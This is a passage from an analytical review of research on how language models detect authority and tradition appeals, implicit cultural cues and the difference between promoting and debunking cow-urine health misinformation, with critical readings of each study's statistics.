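| Naming the triggers in an article (F1) | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Articles with the whole set of triggers right | 13% | 36% |
| Locating the triggers (F1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The models reached these scores with ten annotated articles in the prompt. Without those examples, the best score for locating triggers was 0.15. Agreement between people wasn't high either, since two careful readers often disagree about how a passage affects a reader, but it was more than twice as high as the best model's agreement with the final annotations.

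Naming the triggers looks like a near success until one takes the triggers separately. The models marked authority bias in 30 articles on average, while the annotators had found it in 19, and their average F1 was 0.55. A program that marked authority bias in all 50 articles would get

F1 = 2 × 19 / (50 + 19) = 0.55

For authority bias, the models did no better on average than a program that ignored the text. When they had to locate the passages, their F1 fell to 0.10, and 53% of the passages they marked as authority bias were in articles that contained none.

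Fettach and De Bie also examined the passages that models had marked for authority bias but no annotator had marked for anything. Of these, 59% included a term such as "expert" or "study", or the name of an institution, compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a sentence that merely cited a public health agency as the source of a fact.

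Fettach and De Bie conclude that models respond to the surface cue rather than to how the passage influences a reader. The evidence is good but not decisive. A careful reader who was quick to mark bias would also pick out passages that mention experts, because authority bias occurs in those passages. The models also had less help than the annotators. Their prompt defined authority bias in one line, as relying on an authority "beyond what the evidence supports", and left out the codebook and its sentences about Dr Marsh. The researchers didn't switch on any reasoning mode. A cleaner test would give models a few hundred matched pairs like the Marsh sentences and count how often they mark only the sentence without evidence.

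In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that models can judge reasoning as well as label it. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained one of eight fallacies, including appeals to authority and to tradition. One example was the argument that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick with the tradition. All three models rated the fallacious comments lower on average than the others. The gap was largest for Gemini (2.35 against 3.59) and smallest for Claude (2.19 against 2.85).

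This is encouraging, but the same results could come from a model that treats any mention of tradition as suspect. To rule this out, the experiment would need to include well-reasoned comments that mention tradition, such as one explaining that villagers avoid a certain path because people have often met snakes there.

### Why the definition matters so much

Both sentences about Dr Marsh fit the broad definition of an appeal to authority that Munir and colleagues gave their models. If a model labelled both as appeals to authority, both labels would be correct in the cow-urine study, but one would be wrong under the codebook.

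Human annotators are just as sensitive to the instructions. The 50 articles came from an earlier project whose annotators had labelled persuasion techniques, and Fettach and De Bie compared the two sets of labels on 32 of them. Twelve of these contained authority bias, but the earlier annotators had marked an appeal to authority in only three of those. A user who wants to know where a speaker's standing replaces evidence therefore can't rely on a high score for labelling "appeals to authority", because the label may have meant something else.

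The broad definition is useful for measuring how often promoters mention doctors, since that doesn't require knowing whether a good trial supports each doctor's claim. But a platform that treated every such label as a warning sign would also flag oncologists whose advice is supported by good trials.

### Slavic parliaments and Indian newspapers

*BAIT* has no category for appeals to tradition. The closest is declinism, which presents the past as better than the present. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked 25 techniques in 222 documents from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. One technique, "appeal to values", covers tradition and religion along with fairness, democracy and other things an audience approves of. The paper groups it under "justification", with appeals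 to authority, popularity, fear and group pride.

They tested five models zero-shot (without worked examples), asking whether each sentence contained a technique from the group. The last row of the table gives the estimated score, based on the corpus counts, of a program that answered yes to every sentence.

| F1 for "justification" | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
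| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Yes to every sentence (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

These are poor results. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 beat the simple program in all three languages, and Gemma barely did so in Russian. The same models scored an F1 of up to 0.56 for attacks on somebody's reputation, but that score came from Bulgarian debates, where such attacks are much more common, and this alone raises F1.

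The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. All five were small or inexpensive even when they were new, and they classified single sentences, although a politician may invoke "the faith of our fathers" in one sentence and draw the conclusion in the next. The results also don't show how well the models recognised appeals to tradition alone, because they only had to recognise the group of appeals that includes it.

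Piskorski and colleagues publish scores for each technique, including 0.41 for appeals to values in Polish. These scores come from an older kind of classifier that works from short runs of letters, so they are not results for large language models. The researchers also trained smaller language models on the corpus. The Polish model reached 0.61 for both values and authority. The Bulgarian model scored zero for both, but its test had only eight examples of appeals to values and six of appeals to authority. A model can therefore learn to find appeals to values in Polish speeches, but this doesn't show how well a chatbot would do without training on the corpus.

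Results on Indian news are similar. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) used 1,266 English-language articles about India's farmer protests and the protests over its citizenship law. Without examples, GPT-4o mini averaged an F1 of 0.29 at locating 20 propaganda techniques. Human annotators averaged 0.63 when compared with each other, on a small set that the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

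Afroz and colleagues describe false alarms set off by markers. For example, the system labelled a factual passage that called somebody's actions "unlawful", although the annotators had found nothing persuasive in it. The system also missed the ridicule when a speaker dismissed a promise of quick citizenship as "just a lollipop and a show-off". Most Indian readers would recognise it, but the sentence has no obvious marker.

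### Are models blind to Indian culture?

Munir and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on English text are less useful for interpreting non-Western material, but their own results count against the broadest version of that claim. People accepted 95.5% of the labels for tradition or religion, more than for authority, which is no more Indian than it is American. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which labelled the least, applied the tradition label more often than any other, which they wouldn't have done if they couldn't detect Indian appeals to heritage. GPT-5 labelled efficacy about 15 times as densely as GPT-4o did, but tradition only about 2.4 times as densely.

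Unfamiliar culture is also an unlikely explanation for the failures in *BAIT*. The models couldn't locate authority bias even though the articles were English news on familiar international subjects, which should be well covered in any model's training. Labels were hard in both studies because the models had to judge a statement's role in an argument, such as rebutting a point or substituting for evidence. An open appeal to scripture is easier to spot because the speaker names the scripture.

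This defence of the models covers only overt appeals, in English translation, on one subject. It would be stronger if somebody had put Western folk remedies through the same procedure, because 95.5% acceptance might look low if acceptance were 99% for chicken soup. The published acceptance figures also don't separate promoting videos from debunking ones. Debunking videos had 0.277 tradition labels per 100 words, about 70% of the rate in promoting videos. Some debunkers may have appealed to tradition themselves, for instance by saying that the old physicians never promised to cure cancer. Others may only have quoted a promoter's verse to reject it, in which case the label fits the promoter's words but not the debunker's argument.

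The models may also have missed subtler references, even with a high acceptance rate. A speaker who calls the distillate Sanjivani, after the life-restoring herb, appeals to tradition without mentioning it. If all six models had missed the allusion, there would have been no label to reject, and the acceptance rate would not have fallen.

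## Reading cues that only insiders understand

Some promoters of cow urine call it "sanjeevani", the name of a herb in the Ramayana, a major Hindu epic. In the story, the monkey god Hanuman fetches the herb from the Himalayas to revive the prince Lakshmana, who lies close to death on a battlefield. A viewer who grew up with this story may hear "sanjeevani" as a promise that the remedy works even when a patient is nearly dead, while someone who has never heard it may take the word for a brand name.

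An implicit cue is a word, symbol or reference whose force depends on knowledge that a community shares. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on comments from a French online forum, gives an example. In some French online circles, people write "Suédois" (Swedes) when they mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. This sarcastic usage gets hostile comments past automated filters.

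Promoters who say "sanjeevani" want as many people as possible to understand them, while people who write "Swedes" want outsiders to miss the meaning. A model's training text therefore probably contains far more about the first cue than the second. People have retold, translated and explained the Ramayana for centuries, but few explain a code they are using to avoid moderators.

### Three ways to miss the point

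A model may lack information about the reference. This is the easiest failure to test for, because a researcher can ask the model "What is sanjeevani?" and check the answer.

A model may also fail to apply a reference that it can explain. It might retell the story of Hanuman correctly when asked, but miss the allusion to it in a promoter's video and write only that "the speaker describes cow urine as a traditional herb". A researcher has to test the same model on both tasks to identify this failure, because a weak summary could equally result from missing knowledge.

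*Multilingual in Name Only*, a 2026 study of stories that models wrote in Urdu, contains likely examples of models failing to use cultural facts they know. Native speakers found fluent stories in which Muslim characters are cremated and Punjabi villages have gas stations. Most models would presumably say that Muslims bury their dead if asked.

The remaining failure is missing that a cue means different things to different audiences. In their position paper *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a thumbs-up, which signals approval in Western countries but can express contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. They follow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz in arguing that a symbol has no meaning apart from the people interpreting it and their circumstances, though they do not test this. Their argument exposes a limit of most quizzes, which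 accept only one right answer. A model that always gave the majority's interpretation could get full marks without recognizing that other people understand the symbol differently.

"Sanjeevani" has this problem too. A devout woman with a dying father might hear a promise of rescue, while her cousin might hear a tired advertising phrase. A model that reported only the cousin's reading would underestimate how much the video could affect the woman.

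### Persian stories with the key word left out

*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise a piece of Persian culture that a story implies but never names. Native speakers chose the subjects and wrote facts about them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the facts into short stories, which people then corrected. The test has 592 multiple-choice questions.

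In one story, Maryam comes home and tells her mother that she got the top mark in her class. Her mother fetches a small container, and fragrant smoke fills the room. She moves the container in circles around her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. An Iranian reader will recognise that she is burning espand, the seeds of wild rue, to ward off the evil eye, because Maryam's success might well attract envy.

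One wrong answer written for this story is that the mother lit an incense stick. This fits the smoke and the smell but doesn't give the reason for them. Across all the subjects in the test, such partly correct answers misled models most often. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on surface details and don't combine the clues to identify a specific tradition.

The same kind of mistake would be serious with misinformation that describes cow urine as sanjeevani. Calling sanjeevani "a traditional herb" is partly correct, much as calling espand an incense stick is. But it leaves out the herb's legendary power to revive the dying, which is what makes the word persuasive to a family with a dying relative.

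Ordinary Iranians answered 93% of the questions correctly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 80.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 79.9%. Claude and GPT-4o had helped to write the stories, which could have given them an advantage, but Gemini hadn't and did almost as well. Scores also varied a lot by subject. Three models got more than 90% of the questions about rituals right, while none got above 60% on music. All of these models date from 2024, and their successors may have closed much of the gap.

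A wrong answer in this test could mean that the model didn't know about espand or that it failed to connect espand with the smoke. The researchers didn't ask the models directly what espand was for, so the scores don't show which was the cause.

Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues also translated the stories into English, and the accuracy of the leading models fell by 6.6% to 14.5%. Of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right in Persian but wrong in English, 27% contained a translation error, usually because English had no equivalent term, and another 19% were translated correctly but lost a nuance. The other 54% were translated accurately, so perhaps the Persian wording itself had helped the model recall Persian customs.

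Translation occasionally helped, as when the translator turned "tombak" into "Tombak (a type of Persian drum)" and so gave the model a clue that was missing from the original story.

Both effects matter for the cow-urine studies, which gave models English translations of the Hindi videos. Translating "sanjeevani" as "elixir" would have removed the cue. If the translation added a note about a life-restoring herb, interpreting the cue would not have required knowledge of the story.

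### Confident answers about local facts

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test that covers only knowledge. It has 1,064 questions about local history, beliefs, customs, expressions and symbols, written in 11 languages that include Thai, Korean and Indonesian but not Hindi. Each question has a single short answer that a local source supports. The researchers asked each of 21 models every question five times.

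| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

The ranking combines the "correct" and "correct when it answered" columns, which puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 68.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 seventh with 49.0. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models because it declined so often. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model is safest, since "I'm not sure what that word means here" is a much better answer than a fluent mistake for somebody asking about a remedy.

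Chen and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. Most were right only 20% to 50% of the time on answers that they claimed to be more than 90% sure of. The researchers summarised the problem with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

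A model that claimed 95% confidence in every answer and got 40% right would have a calibration error of 55 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 39.1 points and Qwen3-Next's was 68.2. The researchers call GPT-5.2 reasonably calibrated, at 34.1 points, but an error that large would still mislead anyone who relied on its stated confidence.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models are wrong about culture. The researchers encouraged question writers to try their questions on commercial models first. They also flagged questions that a trial group of models usually got right, which reviewers could then revise or replace. This made the test harder, but it also removed some questions that a model would have answered confidently and correctly. The same model would look better calibrated on a random sample of the questions people ask.

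GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 on the English questions, 65.3 on the Russian ones and 66.5 on the French ones, so the results don't show a simple bias towards English either. The sets differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that it knows France better than Britain or America. But they make it hard to predict how a model would do in Hindi from knowing that most of its training text was in English.

Chen and colleagues accept that cultural competence requires more than knowing local facts. Their test can detect when a model doesn't know a reference, but not when it knows the reference and fails to apply it. Because each question has a single correct answer, the test also can't account for audiences who disagree.

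### What the cow-urine study cites

In their review of earlier work, Khan and colleagues state that built-in biases leave models poorly equipped to interpret culturally specific rhetoric or pick up "implicit societal cues". They cite Liu (2025) for this but don't mention which models Liu examined, what tasks they were given or how well they performed. Without these details, the statement can't support a conclusion about any of the three failures or show that a particular model would misread "sanjeevani", so anyone repeating it would need to cite a measurement.

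They then state that models "consistently fail" to understand India's traditions and dialects accurately, citing *Through the Prism of Culture*, the 2025 study by Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty that includes the priest who sends volunteers for cow urine. Chhikara and colleagues gave models case studies about local practices in caste, kinship, marriage and religion. They concluded that models could describe cultural nuances but often struggled to apply them to a particular situation. This conclusion is milder than "consistently fail" and more informative, because it identifies the problem as applying knowledge rather than lacking it.

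In a small test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the traditional terms in each of 30 transcripts, such as "amrit" and "sanjeevani", and the scientific ones, such as "antioxidants". One of the researchers, a native Hindi speaker, did the same by hand for a third of the transcripts.

| Terms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Scientific | 61% | 53% | 52% |

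GPT-4o missed over two fifths of the traditional terms and did slightly worse on the scientific ones, though with about ten transcripts the difference means very little. A lack of Indian cultural knowledge can't be the main explanation for these errors, because a model trained on Western text should know scientific terms such as "antioxidants". A loose definition of what counted as a term would produce errors of both kinds, as would one annotator's personal judgement.

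The task also did not require GPT-4o to interpret the terms it listed. It could have listed "sanjeevani" because the word looks Sanskrit, without connecting it to Lakshmana or to someone's dying father.

### Codes meant to keep outsiders out

Studies of coded language show that models can miss a reference they have had little chance to learn. In *TOXIFRENCH*, GPT-4o-mini had to explain the comment "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes". It read this as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living in Sweden.

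The same model recognised a distorted spelling of Adolf Hitler's name. It also understood that a comment about parents who "mutilate" a child at birth was an attack on circumcision, although the comment didn't use that word. The sound of the name and the mention of a newborn were clues, but nothing in the sentence about Swedes shows that the word has a second meaning. Delaval and colleagues note that a person who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. They present these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the model succeeds.

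The researchers' labelling method could hide this failure. They recorded a comment as harmless if GPT-4o-mini classified it that way or gave it a toxicity score of 3 or less out of 10. They labelled about 90% of the comments this way, and a person labelled the rest. If GPT-4o-mini took a coded insult literally, the insult would enter the dataset as harmless, and a later model would be marked correct for making the same mistake. A human check of 500 comments supported the rule, but a sample of that size might not include a rare code.

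Models define in-group terms much more accurately when the prompt shows how insiders use them. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied two extremist forums whose members have developed large private vocabularies. Llama 3.3 defined 300 terms from each forum, and experts on these groups graded the definitions. For one forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt explained only what in-group language is, and 90.3% were correct when it also included detailed instructions, the forum's name and ten posts containing the term.

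On the other forum, ten posts brought the figure to 73.5%, and the first post provided nearly all of the benefit. de Kock and colleagues suggest that this forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which readers can't work out from the surrounding sentence. Examples can also mislead. One term had a hostile second meaning, but all ten posts happened to use it literally.

So a model that doesn't know a reference can often work it out. This helps moderators, who can collect posts from a community they are worried about, more than it helps a chatbot that sees one message from one person. The forum terms may be harder for a model than "sanjeevani" in one respect, because AI companies often filter hateful text out of their training data but have no such reason to remove the Ramayana.

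These definition tests gave models the word to explain. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had models find the words themselves. Two trained annotators marked every coded expression in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, including disguised spellings, emoji and ordinary words with a second meaning. Three models, given four worked examples, then looked for coded expressions in the same posts.

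| Model | Posts classified correctly | Coded expressions found | Marked expressions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 48.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 61.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 53.4% | 68.3% |

A program that called every post uncoded would score 55.2% in the first column, so the models' results there are less impressive than they look. The second column is more informative, because a model can classify a post correctly by spotting one coded word and missing another. Even the best model missed nearly two in five of the expressions. When Firoozfar and colleagues added a description of 11 ways people disguise meaning, GPT-5.4 found 62.3% of the expressions, but a smaller share of what it marked was correct.

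### Noticing a cue without being asked

All of these tests reveal to the model that there is something to find. A quiz question about a custom shows that the custom matters, and a multiple-choice question also includes the right meaning among its options. The same is true of tests on overt appeals. In the study by Munir and colleagues, people accepted most of the tradition labels, but the prompt had listed tradition among the things to look for.

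A persuasive video gives no such warning. Suppose someone pastes in a transcript and asks "Is this good advice for my father?" To take account of "sanjeevani", the model has to get through three steps:

chance of using the cue = chance of noticing it × chance of knowing it once noticed × chance of applying it once known

If these chances were 0.6, 0.95 and 0.8, their product would be about 0.46. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could get 95% on a quiz about Hindu epics, which measures only the second chance, and still miss the cue more than half the time.

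*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) comes closest to a test on real Indian messages. More than 3,000 people in Uttar Pradesh donated WhatsApp messages from the months around the 2024 general election. Forty local annotators labelled 16,379 texts, images and videos, with at least three judging each one. Nemani and Garimella compared the annotators' labels with those from several models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and, for widely forwarded videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

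The F1 score was 0.67 for political content, 0.27 for health advice, 0.26 for misleading claims and 0.16 for caste-based hostility. Nemani and Garimella attribute the low scores partly to the content being rare and partly to its meaning being implied rather than stated. Caste hostility often depends on insinuations that a local reader recognises at once.

Much of the difference comes from how rare caste hostility was. For every message that contained it, 55 did not, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of only about 0.04. The same program would get 0.48 for political content, where the ratio was 2.2 to 1. A score of 0.16 for caste hostility is useless for moderation, but it doesn't prove that models are especially bad at recognizing it. When the researchers corrected for the imbalance, the score for caste rose to 0.33 and the one for misleading claims to 0.54, so implied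 meaning may account for some of the remaining errors. The human annotators also often disagreed with each other.

It is also somewhat unclear how these scores were produced. Nemani and Garimella write that they didn't train any model on the labelled messages, but they attribute the higher scores to training on rebalanced data. The scores are therefore only weak evidence of what a chatbot would notice.

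Quiz results may also understate how well models know cues like "sanjeevani". A reference can persuade a large audience only if most of that audience recognises it, so promoters have good reason to choose famous ones, whereas question writers tend to look for facts that models get wrong. With a well-known Hindu symbol, a strong current model is probably more likely to fail to apply the reference, or to overlook how differently two viewers might take it, than not to know it. The same can't be assumed for cues from a small region or an oral tradition, which models are less likely to know.

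A model that misses the cue does little harm when the speaker also promises a cure outright. The cue matters most in a short clip that calls the distillate sanjeevani and shows a smiling old man but makes no explicit medical claim.

Researchers could test this with pairs of short transcripts, one calling the distillate "sanjeevani" and the other calling it "a tonic". They would ask a model what a viewer is likely to believe afterwards, without drawing attention to the word, and only later ask what it means. If the model defined the word correctly but gave the same answer for both transcripts, it would have failed to use a reference it could explain. Asking devout and secular viewers the same question would show whether the model's answer accounted for both audiences. The test would also need innocent uses of the word, such as the name of India's national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani,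 to check that the model can still help people book a doctor without treating the name as a claim about a miracle cure.

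## Telling promotion from debunking

Suppose a doctor in Lucknow makes a video for families who trust gomutra (cow urine). She greets viewers with folded hands, speaks of the cow as sacred, and says they have probably heard that its urine is sanjeevani, the herb that revived Lakshmana. Then she explains that no trial has shown it to treat cancer. Meanwhile, a man promoting gomutra opens his video in a white coat, talking about antioxidants. Anyone who sorted the two videos by vocabulary alone would mistake hers for promotion and his for debunking.

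Debunkers and promoters both have good reasons to borrow each other's language. Devout viewers may stop listening to a doctor who sounds contemptuous of their faith, and in Chauchard and Badrinathan's experiment, corrections that quoted Hindu scripture improved people's judgement of conspiracy headlines. Promoters gain from sounding scientific because even religious people often trust doctors most on medical questions, as Armand and colleagues found in the slums of Lucknow and Kanpur. A model therefore has to work out whether the speaker in a video is using religious or scientific language to promote a claim or to debunk it.

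### Using a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to refer to the fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word itself. The same distinction applies to whole claims. A promoter who says "Cow urine is amrit" (the nectar of immortality) is using the claim. A doctor who says "They'll tell you cow urine is amrit" is mentioning it, and hasn't yet said whether she agrees.

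A speaker can mention a claim without rejecting it. "My grandfather called it amrit, and he was right" reports the grandfather's claim and then endorses it. A model has to work out whose claim it is and then what the present speaker thinks of it. Writers can use quotation marks to help show whose claim it is, but speakers often rely on a sneer or a change of voice, which a transcript doesn't record.

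A correction can devote much of its text to repeating the false belief, as a Hindi debunking script in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* does. It begins with neighbours gossiping about a woman who hasn't conceived. They say she is under a curse and should get a healing ritual from a baba (a faith healer). The narrator then says "But the truth is this" and turns to hormones, blocked tubes and problems in the man. A system that read only the opening lines would find just the false belief.

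Debunkers on TikTok often include a clip of the original speaker. *'Debunk-It-Yourself'* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 14 health professionals who correct claims about nutrition and mental health there. Nine mainly attached their reply to the video they were correcting, and one described playing the first five seconds of the original before responding. A transcript of such a reply starts with the promoter's words.

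Four of the 14 said that TikTok had wrongly moderated their work. One had videos removed and got them back almost instantly after an appeal, and another persuaded TikTok to remove a warning label. The complaints come from a few people who were already unhappy with the platform, and they don't show whether software or a person made the mistakes, or whether the borrowed clips contributed to them.

### Filters that flag the correction

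In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave several systems false social-media posts, mostly about Covid vaccines, and replies that corrected them, and asked whether each text was misinformation. A typical reply repeats a few words of the post it answers, such as "experimental gene therapy".

| System | Corrections wrongly flagged | Misinformation missed |
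|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| RoBERTa fake-news classifier | 97.9% | 5.1% |

RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, missed very little misinformation because it flagged almost everything. GPT-4 did far better, but it still mistook one in ten corrections for the misinformation they were correcting.

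The researchers also asked the GPT models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 23.4% of the corrections. Across these texts and a similar set of replies to hate speech, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had made that mistake and 4.5% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the first error leads to the second. That is plausible, though a confusing reply could also cause both errors separately.

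GPT-4 wrongly flagged corrections more often when they contained quotation marks (25.0%) than when they did not (9.8%), perhaps because people tend to quote the most extreme language word for word. The percentages for all three GPT models are consistent with only 20 of the replies containing quotation marks, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The wrongly flagged replies are more worrying for our doctor, because they were more likely to contain "please", along with "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA". Replies that GPT-4 correctly left alone more often contained "fake", "lying" and "misleading". Gligorić and colleagues infer that models classify replies more accurately when the disagreement is blunt. The evidence is mixed, since "wrong" and "misinformation" were also typical of the wrongly flagged replies, and "please" may simply have been common in replies about gene therapy. But if they're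 right, a debunker who speaks gently to believers is more likely to be mistaken for one.

When a post quotes someone else, a model may wrongly pass it rather than wrongly flag it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), quotations and news reports made up 25% of the posts that models misclassified, and in most of these errors the models passed posts that human annotators had labelled antisemitic. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, has categories for counter-speech that a service flags as hateful and for hateful comments that it lets through as counter-speech. A promoter could exploit the second error by saying "I'm not claiming it cures cancer, but thousands of people say it does".

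### Thirty videos about cow urine

Khan and colleagues predict that models will make the first error with cow-urine videos. They collected 30 videos in English, Hindi and Urdu, and one researcher judged that 24 promote the remedy and six debunk it. Speech-recognition software transcribed the videos, getting about 7% of the words wrong in a small sample that a person checked. GPT-4 translated everything that wasn't in English, and nobody evaluated the translations. Dropping a short phrase like "they say" in translation can make a speaker appear to endorse a claim they were only reporting.

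GPT-4o then listed the traditional and scientific terms in each transcript, and the researchers converted the lists into densities.

| Terms per 100 words | Promoting videos | Debunking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | about 4.4 | about 1.0 |
| Scientific | about 3.2 | about 1.5 |

Khan and colleagues conclude from these figures that debunkers take a more balanced approach, mixing science with tradition to reach an audience that already believes in traditional medicine. They write that a model that treats a high density of traditional terms as a sign of misinformation will "systematically misclassify this sophisticated debunking strategy".

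Promoters, however, used traditional terms at over four times the density that debunkers did, so a crude rule that counted such terms would, on average, separate the two groups quite well. The paper's Mann–Whitney test (U = 130.5) implies that the promoting video had the higher density in about 91% of the 144 possible pairs of one promoting and one debunking video.

The debunkers are not clearly more balanced either. Traditional terms make up 58% of the promoters' total and 40% of the debunkers', so both groups are about equally far from an even split. The researchers cite a second test (U = 133.0) as confirmation that the debunkers are balanced, but they don't say exactly what it compared. It probably compared scientific terms, in which case it shows only that promoters used more of those too.

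Khan and colleagues also warn about models that treat scientific language as a mark of credibility. In these videos, promoters used scientific terms about twice as densely as debunkers, so such a model would mostly err by rating promoters as credible. This is another problem for the argument, because the model would leave misinformation up, which is a serious failure but not the censorship of debunkers.

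GPT-4o, one of the models whose ability the paper questions, produced all of these densities. Khan and colleagues call its F1 scores, 59% for traditional terms and 52% for scientific ones, robust enough for an exploratory study, yet they conclude that Western-trained models are badly equipped to analyse such material. These views are hard to reconcile, because the densities are reliable only if GPT-4o recognised the vocabulary well enough to tell the two groups apart.

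The gap in traditional terms is probably still real. Errors that affected both groups equally would not remove it. For errors alone to produce it, GPT-4o would have had to miss far more terms in the debunking videos, for instance more than three quarters of them while finding every one in the promoting videos. Video length could explain part of the gap, because the prompt asked for each term only once. If the densities also count each term once, a long video that keeps repeating "amrit" will look less traditional than a short one.

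A few debunkers may talk very much like promoters, which an average would hide. The debunking video had the higher density in the equivalent of 13.5 of the 144 pairs, and a single unusual video could account for them all. The contrast is also weaker in Munir and colleagues' 100 videos, where appeals to tradition were only about 1.4 times as dense in promotion as in debunking. Khan and colleagues quote several promoters but no debunkers, so a reader can't see what the sophisticated strategy sounds like. Counting terms can't show this either, because a debunker who says "amrit" to honour a tradition gets the same score as one who says it to mock a salesman.

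The claim that models wrongly flag debunkers is an inference, because no model in the study classified a video's stance. The researchers had a stance label for every transcript, so they could have asked GPT-4o which videos promote the remedy and compared its answers with those labels. Six debunking videos would still have been too few for a firm result, because a model that wrongly flags 39% of debunkers would get all six right about one time in 20.

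### A stance test on opioid myths

In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also ran this kind of test, using YouTube videos and eight myths about opioid addiction. One myth was that medication for the addiction merely replaces one drug with another. Six clinical researchers labelled 310 videos as supporting each myth, opposing it or doing neither. Ten language models then tried to do the same using each video's title, description, tags and transcript.

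GPT-4o did best with five worked examples in the prompt, reaching a macro F1 of 0.82 to 0.87 depending on the myth. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A model that labelled every video "supporting" couldn't score above 0.33.

One of the two best scores, 0.87, was for the claim that the drug kratom is a safe, non-addictive alternative to opioids. Of the eight claims, this is the most similar to the cow-urine claims because it promotes a remedy. Debunkers of kratom presumably have to repeat its promised benefits too, but GPT-4o usually distinguished debunking from promotion.

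These are good results for a model from 2024, and they count against any general claim that language models can't tell promotion from debunking. They don't settle the Indian case, though. The search queries were in English, and the myths don't depend on sacred vocabulary. Titles and tags may have revealed a video's stance, whereas Khan and colleagues worked from transcripts alone. The researchers also used GPT-4o's own predictions to choose a balanced set of videos, which could have favoured it slightly. And a macro F1 of 0.87 doesn't show how many opposing videos the model labelled as supporting, an error that would suppress debunking videos.

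Jung and colleagues found GPT-4o too expensive to run on all of the 164,000 recommended videos they wanted to study. They trained a much smaller model on GPT-4o's labels, but its macro F1 was only 0.60 to 0.78, so they used it for the easy videos and passed the doubtful ones to GPT-4o. A platform that used only the small model to save money would make considerably more mistakes than the best published score suggests.

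### What a wrongful flag costs

Suppose a platform has 800 promoting videos and 200 debunking ones, the same proportions as in Khan and colleagues' collection. Suppose also that its filter catches 90% of the promoting videos and wrongly flags 30% of the debunking ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Debunking | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

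The filter's precision is 0.92 and its F1 is 0.91, even though it flagged 60 of the 200 corrections.

Viewers would not necessarily be worse off if the platform removed everything flagged. Promoting videos outnumbered debunking videos four to one before the removal, and afterward 140 debunking videos remain against 80 promoting ones. Someone who cared only about the overall mix might accept losing some debunking videos.

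The damage depends on which corrections disappear. Suppose 70 of the 200 debunkers speak in devotional terms, and 55 of the 60 wrongly flagged videos are theirs. Devout viewers would then have 15 such videos left. The other 125 surviving corrections might do little for them if they distrust a doctor with no feeling for the tradition. The prediction by Khan and colleagues therefore deserves a proper test, even though their own data don't support it very well.

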